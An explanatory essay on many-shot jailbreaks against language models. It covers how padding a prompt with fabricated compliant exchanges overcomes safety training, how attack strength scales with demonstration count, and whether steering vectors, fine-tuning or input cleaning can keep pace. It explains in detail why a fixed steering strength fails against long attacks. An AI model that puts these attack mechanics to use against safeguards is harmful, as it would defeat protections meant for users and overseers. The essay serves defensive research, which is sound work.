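# Can defences inside a language model hold against attacks made of in-context demonstrations?

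## Many-shot jailbreaks and the defences that act inside the model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The attack needs a long prompt but doesn't require clever wording or access to the model's code. Long prompts became easier to use as context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023, the size of a long essay, and that some models could take in a million or more a little over a year later.

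An attacker can only write text. The defender, who runs the model, can add a warning to the prompt or filter the input, but can also retrain the model or change the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. It is an open question whether the defences that act inside the model still work as the number of demonstrations grows, and whether they work against attackers who know about them.

### What the defender can reach

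A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is often used in this field, has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the incoming vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a change made at layer 12 remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

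An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token, and it varies with the prompt. The weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine every update, are the same for all users. An attacker who can only type can therefore change the activations through the prompt but cannot change the weights.

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a user asks outright who the murderer is, the model refuses to answer. An attacker instead writes a prompt containing a hundred short exchanges. In each one, a user asks about a different novel and an assistant names the killer. The prompt ends with a question about a novel that has not come up. If there are enough exchanges before that question, the model names the killer. Each exchange is called a demonstration, or shot, and the number of exchanges is the shot count, *N*.

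Many-shot jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words beside their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word without being told to. A many-shot jailbreak uses the same ability with harmful examples, and it is awkward to remove in large part because customers want that ability.

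The simplest internal defence is a steering vector. To build one for the detective novels, the defender collects a set of prompts *D*⁺ in which the assistant gives the ending away and a set *D*⁻ in which it declines, records the activation *h* at some layer ℓ for each prompt (often at the last token), averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

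This difference of means is a direction in activation space that runs from declining to spoiling. While the model generates its answer, the defender replaces the activation at that layer with

$$h_\ell \;\leftarrow\; h_\ell + m\,v_\ell$$

where *m* is the steering strength. A positive *m* pushes towards giving the ending away and a negative *m* pushes away from it. Nothing happens to the weights, so the defender can switch the vector on and off at will. In the plain version *v* and *m* are the same for every input, which makes it a fixed intervention. Other designs let the size of the push depend on the activations that the prompt has produced, or fine-tune the model so that its internal states on harmful content veer off and generation breaks down (representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers).

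There is some reason to think that steering a model's activations could affect many-shot jailbreaks. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful query and tracked the activation at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba. As they added demonstrations, the activation moved gradually from the region of harmful prompts into the region of benign ones. A defender might be able to move it back, and one line of work even describes the effects of demonstrations and steering with a single law. However, they saw this shift in a projection of thousands of dimensions onto two, and it may accompany the attack without causing it to succeed.

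### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied the attack systematically in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, testing it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, all long superseded. They wrote the demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to be harmless. They shuffled these exchanges, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target question and sent everything as one query. This requires API access, because consumer chat products do not let users insert a false history.

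On Claude 2.0, five demonstrations had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on requests that ranged from insults to violent and deceptive content. The team tested prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens on requests for harmful help, and the attack's effectiveness did not level off. On yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

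Attackers do not need examples of the specific content they want. When the target question concerned deception, demonstrations from all the other categories worked about as well as the standard attack, though demonstrations from discrimination alone failed. Varied examples can replace relevant ones, so someone who lacks dangerous knowledge could still write a prompt that elicits it.

To see how the attack grows, Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. An answer with probability one half has an NLL of 0.69, and one with probability one in a hundred has an NLL of 4.6. A lower NLL means a stronger attack, and the measure shows changes in strength long before any attack succeeds, when the probability is still minute. But it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The NLL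 of a harmful answer several paragraphs long stays in the hundreds even when the attack is going well, because no model gives much probability to one exact string of words.

Averaged over many target questions, the NLL followed a power law in the shot count:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid N \text{ demonstrations})\big] = C\,N^{-\alpha} + K$$

*K* is the floor that the NLL approaches as *N* grows without limit. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log NLL = log *C* − α log *N*. The line starts at log *C*, the intercept, and falls with steepness α, the slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no demonstrations (though the formula only begins at *N* = 1) and the slope as the speed of in-context learning. Since a high NLL means a weak attack, a defender wants a high intercept and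 a shallow slope.

Performance on question-answering and common-sense tests unrelated to safety also improved as a power law in the number of examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations. Both results fit the idea that the attack is just in-context learning. If so, a defence that removes the attack may also remove something useful. However, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) cites follow-up work suggesting that context length has an effect of its own, even when the filler is benign or meaningless.

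### What fine-tuning did in 2024

Anil and colleagues then tested how training changes the intercept and the slope. They first followed the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for preferred ones. Both methods raised the intercept without reducing the slope.

Next they trained the model against the attack directly. They built a dataset of harmless responses to many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations, fine-tuned on it, and tested with prompts of up to thirty. The intercept rose during training, but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, again with up to ten demonstrations but on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, gave the same result. *K* changed little in any of these experiments. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work that fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

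Written warnings did better, at least in one test. A 205-shot attack on the deception requests succeeded 61% of the time. Placing examples of refusals ahead of the prompt lowered that rate only to 54%, while placing warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings degrade ordinary use, but the result weakens the case for defences that operate on activations, because a warning is much easier to install.

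### A different result in 2025

Ackerman and Panickssery (Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper) repeated the exercise on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same power law in the unmodified model. They then tried two defences, separately and together.

With input cleaning, a company that hosts a model can strip from user input the special tokens that chat models use to mark who is speaking. The attacker then has to invent substitutes, such as the word "Assistant" in brackets. The fine-tuning used around 4,000 examples, which included normal conversations, a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning, and many-shot attacks that end with the assistant refusing or answering politely. Half of the attacks used the genuine markers and half used invented ones.

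The table gives the fitted lines for attacks on cleaned input, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used examples from the Harmful1 and Insults sets but not from the other two. A negative slope means the attack becomes more effective with each added demonstration.

| Test set | Slope, untuned | Slope, fine-tuned | Intercept, untuned | Intercept, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
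| Harmful2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

This is close to the reverse of the 2024 finding. The intercepts barely moved, while the slope reached zero or went slightly past it on three sets and became about 40% less steep on the fourth. Input cleaning without fine-tuning also flattened the slope on the three harmful sets, but left it at −0.013 on Insults. The generated answers show the same pattern. With genuine markers and 48 demonstrations on Insults, two stronger models acting as judges rated 3% to 4% of the untuned model's answers as appropriate, compared with 27% to 46% with cleaning alone and 97% to 100% for the fine-tuned model.

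The fine-tuned model seemed to keep its in-context learning. In the one test of this, it did as well as before on a puzzle that a model can only solve from the examples in the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests, but the judges preferred the untuned model's style in long ordinary conversations.

The training data and the weakness of the model may explain why the two studies disagree. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the invented markers in their training data, and report that without them the model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that cleaning helps partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is weak and may fail to parse unfamiliar markers. The 2024 results support that suspicion, because changing the markers in that work did not change the slope of the attack and, if anything, made the attack more effective.

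The tests also differed in length relative to training. The 2025 training prompts ran from 8 demonstrations to 49 or 65, depending on the set, and the tests stopped at 48. So the model never faced a prompt longer than those it had trained on, whereas the 2024 tests went to three times the training length. The flat slopes carried over to new content in Harmful2 and Harmful3, but it is unknown whether they carry over to longer prompts, and the context window of 8,192 tokens left little room to test this. By Ackerman and Panickssery's own figures, the defence succeeded only partly on Harmful1. They project that the attack would start to succeed against the fine-tuned model there at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a context window four times as long as the model has.

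They also tried activation steering, and it failed. Their vectors captured who was speaking (the model itself or someone else, user text or assistant text), on the theory that a model that could tell the false assistant from itself would not imitate it. They varied the layer, the steering strength and the method of scaling. In every version, the steering was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or strong enough to disrupt normal use of the context as well. They tested only one small model and one family of vectors, none of them built from harmful and harmless behaviour, so the result does not settle much about steering in general, but it is an early example of the trade-off that any steering defence has to manage.

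### How exposed current models are

Nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence whether defences inside a model hold against many-shot attacks. A search for many-shot figures on models released in 2026 found none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes harmlessness tests in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, which differ from many-shot attacks.

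The newest figures, from Chen and colleagues in May 2026, cover models from 2024 and 2025. With 32 demonstrations and no added defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 10.2% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours. The rate was 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 256 demonstrations, it rose to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The open-model figures need some care because the paper reports two different rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 32 demonstrations. One passage puts it at 39.5%, and another puts it at 22.0%, rising to 39.5% at 256.

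The large commercial models of 2025 were much harder to break with many-shot prompts than Claude 2.0 had been, but they were not immune. They were more vulnerable to Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns, which succeeded against GPT-4o on 46% of the same requests and on every request in a second set. Newer kinds of model are still affected by many-shot attacks. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that success rose with the number of harmful demonstrations in every multimodal model it covers. However, success rates at one or two shot counts do not show whether a developer has flattened the curve of success against shot count or only shifted it.

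### Intercept and slope as a yardstick

The difference matters because of what the power law implies about cost to the attacker. Suppose the harmful answer becomes likely enough once the NLL falls to some threshold τ. Solving the law for *N* gives the number of demonstrations that the attack needs:

$$N_\tau = \left(\frac{C}{\tau - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A defence that only raises *C* multiplies this number by a constant. If *C* doubles, the attacker needs 32 times as many demonstrations when α is 0.2, but only four times as many when α is 0.5. The same improvement therefore helps less on models that learn faster in context, which in the 2024 data were the larger ones. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that 32 times may well be enough for a model with a short window, but they worry that an attacker can combine methods. When they added a second jailbreak to each demonstration, an instruction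 to begin the answer with an enthusiastic yes, the harmful answer became more likely at every length they tried. An attack that lowers *C* in this way cancels a defence that raised it by the same factor.

With *C*, *K* and τ held fixed, halving the slope α squares the number of demonstrations an attack needs, so an attack that needed 100 would need 10,000. Flattening the slope to α = 0 stops the attack, because further demonstrations then have no effect. Raising the floor *K* to τ or above would also stop it, though none of the training in either study is known to have done this. A defence that changes only the intercept delays the attack. Tests of a steering vector should therefore measure whether a given strength *m* reduces how quickly the attack strengthens as demonstrations are added, or only changes its starting level. If it changes only the starting level, an attacker with enough room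 in the context can overcome any fixed *m* by adding demonstrations.

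## The view that demonstrations and steering trade off on one scale

A defender who steers a model against a many-shot attack needs to know how much steering cancels how many demonstrations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) proposed a formula for this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, later published at ICML. They argue that demonstrations and steering both shift the log odds of a behaviour, and that their effects add. If the formula holds for harmful requests, a fixed amount of steering changes the log odds of compliance at the start of an attack, but not how quickly demonstrations raise them.

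### Evidence and prior

The log odds of a behaviour are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it occurs and the probability that it doesn't. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −4.6 means about 1%. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns log odds back into a probability. It is almost flat when the probability is near 0 or 1 and steep in between, so the same change in log odds changes the probability much more in the middle of the range than near either end.

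Bigelow and colleagues start from an existing theory of in-context learning. It holds that a model learns many latent concepts, such as languages, tasks and personalities, from its training text and uses the prompt to infer which of them applies. Let *c* be one such concept, say a psychopathic speaker, and *c*′ everything else. They call the probability of *c* given the prompt the model's "belief" in *c*, and estimate it from the model's answers.

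A safety-trained model starts with a low prior probability for *c*. Each demonstration of a psychopathic answer is evidence for *c*. On this account, steering changes the prior and leaves the evidence as it is. In the detective-novel example, a hundred exchanges in which the assistant names the killer are evidence that this assistant gives endings away. A vector that pushes towards discretion lowers the model's starting estimate, and the hundred exchanges then raise it by as much as before.

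### Deriving the formula

Let *x* be a prompt with *N* demonstrations. Bayes' rule, written in log odds, splits the belief in *c* into a prior term and an evidence term:

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \;+\; \log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}$$

For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer in the prompt that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's likelihood. Every answer in their prompts fits the persona, so log *P*(*x*|*c*) stays at 0 while log *P*(*x*|*c*′) falls in proportion to *N*. An ideal reasoner's log odds would therefore rise by the same amount with each demonstration.

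Real models gain less from later examples, as the power law of Anil and colleagues shows. The derivation takes that law as the loss on the *n*-th example, *Cn*^(−α) above its floor, with α between 0 and 1. It then adds up the loss over all *N* examples and divides by *N*, the ideal reasoner's total, which gives a discount factor:

$$\tau(N) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} C\,n^{-\alpha} \;\approx\; \frac{C}{1-\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha} \;=\; \gamma N^{-\alpha}$$

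Discounting the ideal reasoner's *N* gives the evidence term, γ*N*^(1−α), where γ is *C*/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, an attacker has to quadruple the number of demonstrations to double the evidence.

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores each concept as a direction in activation space and that an activation is a weighted sum of such directions. If so, a linear classifier can read the log odds of *c* from the activation *h* as *w*·*h* plus a constant, where *w* points along the concept's direction. Adding *m* times the steering vector *v* changes this reading to

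$$w\cdot(h + m v) + \text{constant} \;=\; \big(w\cdot h + \text{constant}\big) + m\,(w\cdot v)$$

The extra term does not contain *h*, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. Writing *a* for *w*·*v* and *b* for the log prior odds without steering gives the full formula:

$$\text{log odds} \;=\; a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \sigma(\text{log odds})$$

Some of the paper's equations have a minus sign in front of the log odds inside the sigmoid, which would mean that demonstrations make the behaviour less likely. The final formula and the measured curves agree only with *p* = σ(log odds).

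The crossover point *N*\* is the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero gives γ*N*^(1−α) = −(*am* + *b*), and solving for *N* gives

$$N^*(m) \;=\; \left[\frac{-(a\,m + b)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This only makes sense while *am* + *b* is negative, because a positive value means the behaviour is already more likely than not without any demonstrations.

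### The experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of questions about personality. Three cover the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is yes to half and no to the rest, so a model cannot match the persona by always agreeing. The format also lets researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output.

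They placed between 0 and 128 demonstrations in the prompt and steered at a single layer with strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of demonstrations and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to 725 of these averages for each model and question set. To check the fit, they left out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted those results from the rest.

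| Model | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation with measured *N*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |

The curves had the predicted S shape. As demonstrations were added, the persona's answers hardly became more common at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off near certainty. Negative steering moved the whole curve towards more demonstrations and positive steering towards fewer. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but matched the persona after only a few demonstrations. This fits the earlier finding that larger models learn faster in context, which makes them harder to defend.

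The formula also worked outside these personas, though less consistently. The held-out correlation was 0.87 for openness, a trait the models already show. It was 0.96 for a task in which the demonstrations swap the labels for positive and negative financial news, even though that task has three possible answers and needs many more demonstrations.

A four-constant formula that predicts this much held-out behaviour is a strong result, but correlation is an easy test to pass. Much of the data lies on the plateau near certainty, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. The larger problem for defence is that the formula describes the mean over 100 random prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits averages better than raw data. An attacker can send many prompts and keep the ones that work, so steering that holds on average may still fail against the most effective prompts.

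### Where steering stops working

Steering followed the formula only within a limited range of strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, this was about −3 to 3 for the Dark Triad sets and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilism sets. Beyond that range, the share of persona answers moved towards 50%, even with very long prompts. A defender who steered too hard could therefore do harm when there are few demonstrations, because a model that almost never gave the persona's answer would start giving it about half the time.

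A theoretical result helps to explain the figure of 50%. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that when a vector is added at every position of the prompt and its strength grows without limit, the output of a standard transformer stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale their activations before each computation, so a large enough vector makes everything else in them negligible, and the vector alone determines which tokens the model produces. A model in that state has the same preference for "Yes" on every question. The persona's answer is yes on exactly half of the questions, so the model would match it half the time whatever that preference was. A defender who looked only at the average could mistake this for a partial success, even though the model's answers no longer depend on the question.

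Steering worsens a model's predictions well before that point. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rises with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small, so doubling a weak push makes the increase about four times as large. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero in eleven real models, where the probability of the steered concept mostly followed a sigmoid, as Bigelow and colleagues had found. They suggest first finding the strength at which a model degenerates, then choosing a lower value that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

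Other experiments also suggest that the usable range of steering strengths is narrow. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) searches only strengths between −2 and 2 because performance degrades outside that range. The agreement is only rough, because the effect of a given *m* depends on the length of the vector, and strengths in different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

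Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft. They suggest that such a model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method of building vectors may be at fault, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. In the models that did respond, steering usually worked at one or a few layers and did little at the others. Where steering has no effect, *a* is close to zero and no value of *m* moves the crossover point.

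### What a fixed push buys

An example with made-up constants shows how quickly a defender runs out of room. Take *a* = 2, *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that

$$\text{log odds} = 2m - 6 + \sqrt{N}$$

Without steering, the log odds reach zero when √*N* = 6, so the behaviour has even odds at 36 demonstrations. Steering at *m* = −1 raises this number to 64 (√*N* = 8), and steering at *m* = −3 raises it to 144 (√*N* = 12). The table shows the steering strengths that would hold the behaviour at even odds and at a probability of 1%.

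| Demonstrations | Unsteered log odds | Unsteered probability | *m* for even odds | *m* for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2 | 12% | none needed | −1.3 |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 0 | −2.3 |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | −1 | −3.3 |
| 144 | 6 | 99.8% | −3 | −5.3 |
| 256 | 10 | over 99.9% | −5 | −7.3 |
| 1,024 | 26 | over 99.9% | −13 | −15.3 |

If steering stops working at a strength of about *m* = −3, as it did on the Dark Triad sets, the defender can keep the probability of the behaviour below 50% for up to 144 demonstrations. Doing the same against 256 would take a strength below −5, which is beyond the range where steering works. A 50% chance is a poor target for a safety measure. At *m* = −3, a defender who wants the behaviour to appear at most 1% of the time can manage that only up to 54 demonstrations, so 64 is already too many.

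In the formula, steering appears only in the term *am*, next to *b*. It therefore changes the intercept and has no effect on γ or α, which set how fast evidence builds up. To hold the line as the attack grows, the defender has to choose

$$m \;<\; -\,\frac{b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}}{a}$$

so the push has to grow in step with *N*^(1−α). The usable range of *m* puts a ceiling on it, while the attacker's only ceiling is the length of the context window. The roughly 250-fold growth in context windows between 2023 and 2024 lets the evidence term grow about 16-fold when α is 0.5.

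Steering still helps the defender. In the example, the attacker needs 28 extra demonstrations to offset the first unit of steering, 36 more for the second and 44 more for the third. If the model has a short context window, or the company that runs it limits how much a user can send, moderate steering may be enough. Steering could also be combined with training that lowers *b*, since their effects would add.

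### How far the curve extends

These calculations assume that the formula holds beyond 128 demonstrations, the most that the experiments tested. The held-out checks show that the formula can predict results for a steering strength left out of the fit. A defender would need to know whether a formula fitted to short prompts also predicts what happens in long ones, which the checks did not test because they never held out shot counts.

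There is also an inconsistency between the assumption that the derivation starts from and the curve it ends with. It starts from a law in which the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the demonstrated answer falls as a power of *N*. In the final formula the NLL is log(1 + e^(−*L*)), where *L* is the log odds. Once *L* is large, this is close to e^(−*L*), and since *L* grows as γ*N*^(1−α), the NLL shrinks roughly as

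$$\text{NLL} \;\approx\; e^{-b-am}\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big)$$

which eventually falls faster than any power of *N*. The mismatch enters with the discount factor, where the derivation uses a sum of losses to scale log odds, which are a different quantity.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose the attack in the example reaches even odds at 36 demonstrations, and compare the formula with a power law that has the same α and no floor. At 256 demonstrations, the formula gives log odds of 10, or near certainty, while the power law gives log odds of only 1.2, or a probability of 77%. Assuming that steering still adds *am*, a defender would need *m* = −5 to get back to even odds under the formula, which is impossible, but only about −0.6 under the power law, which is easy.

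The evidence favours the formula on yes/no questions. The models reached long plateaus near certainty within 128 demonstrations, and the crossover points under negative steering moved about as far as predicted. The evidence is much less clear for harmful requests. The 2024 measurements on long harmful answers followed a power law, and if that still holds when a defender steers the model, a fixed steering push has much better prospects than the table suggests.

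A close fit within the tested range will not settle this, because different formulas can fit the same data. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived another law from Bayes' rule and found it as accurate as existing scaling laws on GPT-2 models of several sizes. They also suppressed a behaviour with fine-tuning, then brought it back with demonstrations, and their law predicted when it would return. This supports the general idea that training lowers a prior which demonstrations can overcome, but they did not test demonstrations and steering together.

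### From yes/no answers to harmful requests

Bigelow and colleagues present the formula as a way to predict sudden changes in behaviour, including those in many-shot jailbreaks, and mention safety as one use for such predictions. They did not set out to test a defence, and their experiments included no attacker who adapted to the steering and no harmful requests that a model would refuse.

A model needs only one token to answer "Yes" to a statement about manipulating people, but it needs hundreds to write instructions for a weapon, and a safety-trained model may refuse at the start or stop partway through. Refusal is a separate behaviour with its own direction in activation space, and the persona questions barely test it, so a vector that makes a model sound less psychopathic may not make it any more likely to refuse.

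Steering may weaken a model's defences. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited vectors built by the same difference-of-means method and found that they changed the success rate of jailbreaks, with larger effects in larger models. It traced the changes to interference with refusal. Removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the problem but did not fully restore the model's original safety. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often. A defender would therefore have to measure jailbreak success directly, even if a vector works well on personality questions.

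The assumption that concepts have nearly perpendicular directions is also doubtful. If it held, steering against one concept would barely affect the others. *Stories in Space*, a 2026 study of how a model's estimates of concepts change over the course of a story, reports that steering had a steady effect that grew with its strength, but that steering for sadness also changed the estimate for anger. The formula can still hold despite some of this spillover, because *a* is fitted to the data, but it doesn't account for the side effects on other concepts.

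### Tests by other groups

Other researchers adopted the formula in 2026, some as a premise and some as a hypothesis. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of how to shape what a model learns from rewards, assumes that prompts add evidence for an unwanted concept and that steering shifts the concept's prior log odds. This shows that the idea has been useful, but it adds no independent evidence for the formula.

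Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted a version of the curve to a different task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden grid or ring, and measured how often its next word was a valid neighbour. When they mixed the two kinds of walk, the model settled on the grid later if there was more evidence for the ring, as expected if the two hypotheses compete. They also steered the model with the difference between its average activations on grids and on rings. This recovered about 45% of the gap between the model's preferences in the two settings, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

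Their version has a floor and a ceiling, so the probability need not run all the way from 0 to 1:

$$p(N) = p_0 + (q - p_0)\,\sigma\big(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big)$$

With these terms, *N*\* marks the halfway point between *p*₀ and *q*, which may be far from even odds. A defence that lowered the ceiling *q* would limit the attack at every length, an effect the original formula cannot represent. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both infers the hidden structure and copies patterns it has just seen. If many-shot jailbreaks also rely partly on copying, steering against the concept might not affect that part of the attack.

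Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a constant shift most directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed models a record of coin tosses, steered them with a vector for the difference between records of mostly heads and mostly tails, and then added new tosses. When they applied the vector only once, at the end of the record, it changed the model's prediction at first, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect in two 8-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the vector's effect. A defender who wants the shift in the formula therefore has to keep steering while the model reads the demonstrations.

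When Li and colleagues kept the vector in place at every position, its effect varied by model. In Llama-3.1-8B it shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as the formula requires. In Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and larger model, the shift grew as more tosses arrived. In Qwen3-8B the vector made no difference to the prediction until new tosses came in. It then cut the model's response to sixteen of them from 0.67 to 0.10, where 1 means the prediction fully follows the new tosses. A fixed vector whose effect grows as evidence accumulates would help a defender by flattening the slope of an attack, but the formula rules out such an effect. The experiments used coin tosses, with at most 32 new ones after the record, and the Qwen3-8B result holds for only one direction of the vector because the other failed a validity check.

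Li and colleagues also found that the layout of the evidence can matter as much as the amount. After a record of 64 tosses, 16 new ones on a separate line clearly changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction, while the same 16 added to the end of the existing line had no effect. If harmful demonstrations behave the same way, γ depends on how the attacker formats the prompt, and a defence with *m* set for one format could fail against another format with the same number of demonstrations.

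## The view that internal suppression outlasts safety text in the prompt

A fixed amount of steering may fail against a long attack and still be worth having if the alternatives fail sooner. The main alternative is safety text, such as warnings or examples of refusal, which the company hosting a model can add to the system prompt (a block of instructions that the user doesn't write) or elsewhere in the input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, make the best case that suppression inside the model holds up better than such text. They report that a single trained vector withstood attacks that defeated written instructions.

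A model processes a safety instruction like any other text in the prompt, so an attacker can bury it under other material or tell the model to disregard it. In the detective-novel example, the instruction never to give away an ending is one sentence competing with a hundred exchanges that violate it. A steering vector isn't part of the prompt, so the attacker can't quote it or cancel it with another instruction. The defender can also add it again at every token, however long the prompt becomes.

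Wu writes in Stanford NLP Group's *On representation steering* (2025) that attacks can "override or dilute" a suppression prompt. He concedes that methods that act on activations still trail prompting on AxBench, a benchmark of how well a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers. He also concedes that prompts require little extra computation. Once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1%. The case for steering therefore depends on its robustness to attack.

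### A vector trained in both directions

Wu and colleagues train their vectors with a method called RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering) instead of taking a difference of means. For each concept, they collected 72 examples, each with an instruction *x*, an ordinary answer *y* and an answer *y*ᶜ that includes the concept. One instruction for the concept of online gambling is to name the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The ordinary answer lists them, and the other describes them in terms of card decks and roulette wheels.

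The training objective has a positive half and a negative half. The positive half adds the vector *w* to the activation *h*, with a strength *m* drawn at random from a set of positive values, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta^{+} \;=\; \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\,\log p\big(y^c \mid x,\; h + m w\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log p\big(y \mid x,\; h + m w\big)$$

Dividing by |*y*|, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps long answers from scoring worse just for being long. The weight β⁺ is the gap between the log probabilities the unmodified model gives to *y* and *y*ᶜ, with a minimum of 1. Answers that the unmodified model would hardly ever have produced therefore count for more.

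The negative half reverses the preference. It removes the direction *w* from the activation and rewards the ordinary answer:

$$\Delta^{-} \;=\; \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\,\log p\big(y \mid x,\; \text{null}(h)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y^c|}\,\log p\big(y^c \mid x,\; \text{null}(h)\big)$$

Here β⁻ is the same weight with the two answers swapped, and it is usually 1. Training adjusts *w* to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta^{+}) + \log \sigma(\Delta^{-})\big]$$

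which falls as the two differences grow. Because both halves share one vector, training favours a direction that brings the concept in when the defender adds it and takes the concept out when the defender removes it.

"Reference-free" means that the objective has no penalty for moving away from the unmodified model. An earlier two-way method, BiPO, had one. Wu and colleagues dropped it because it discourages adding concepts that the unmodified model would almost never mention, such as roulette in a list of fictional families. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, BiPO vectors scored about 0.2 out of 2 at adding concepts, while RePS vectors scored between 0.6 and 0.9.

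### What the nulling step removes

The removal in the negative half is

$$\text{null}(h) \;=\; h \;-\; \frac{\text{ReLU}(h\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

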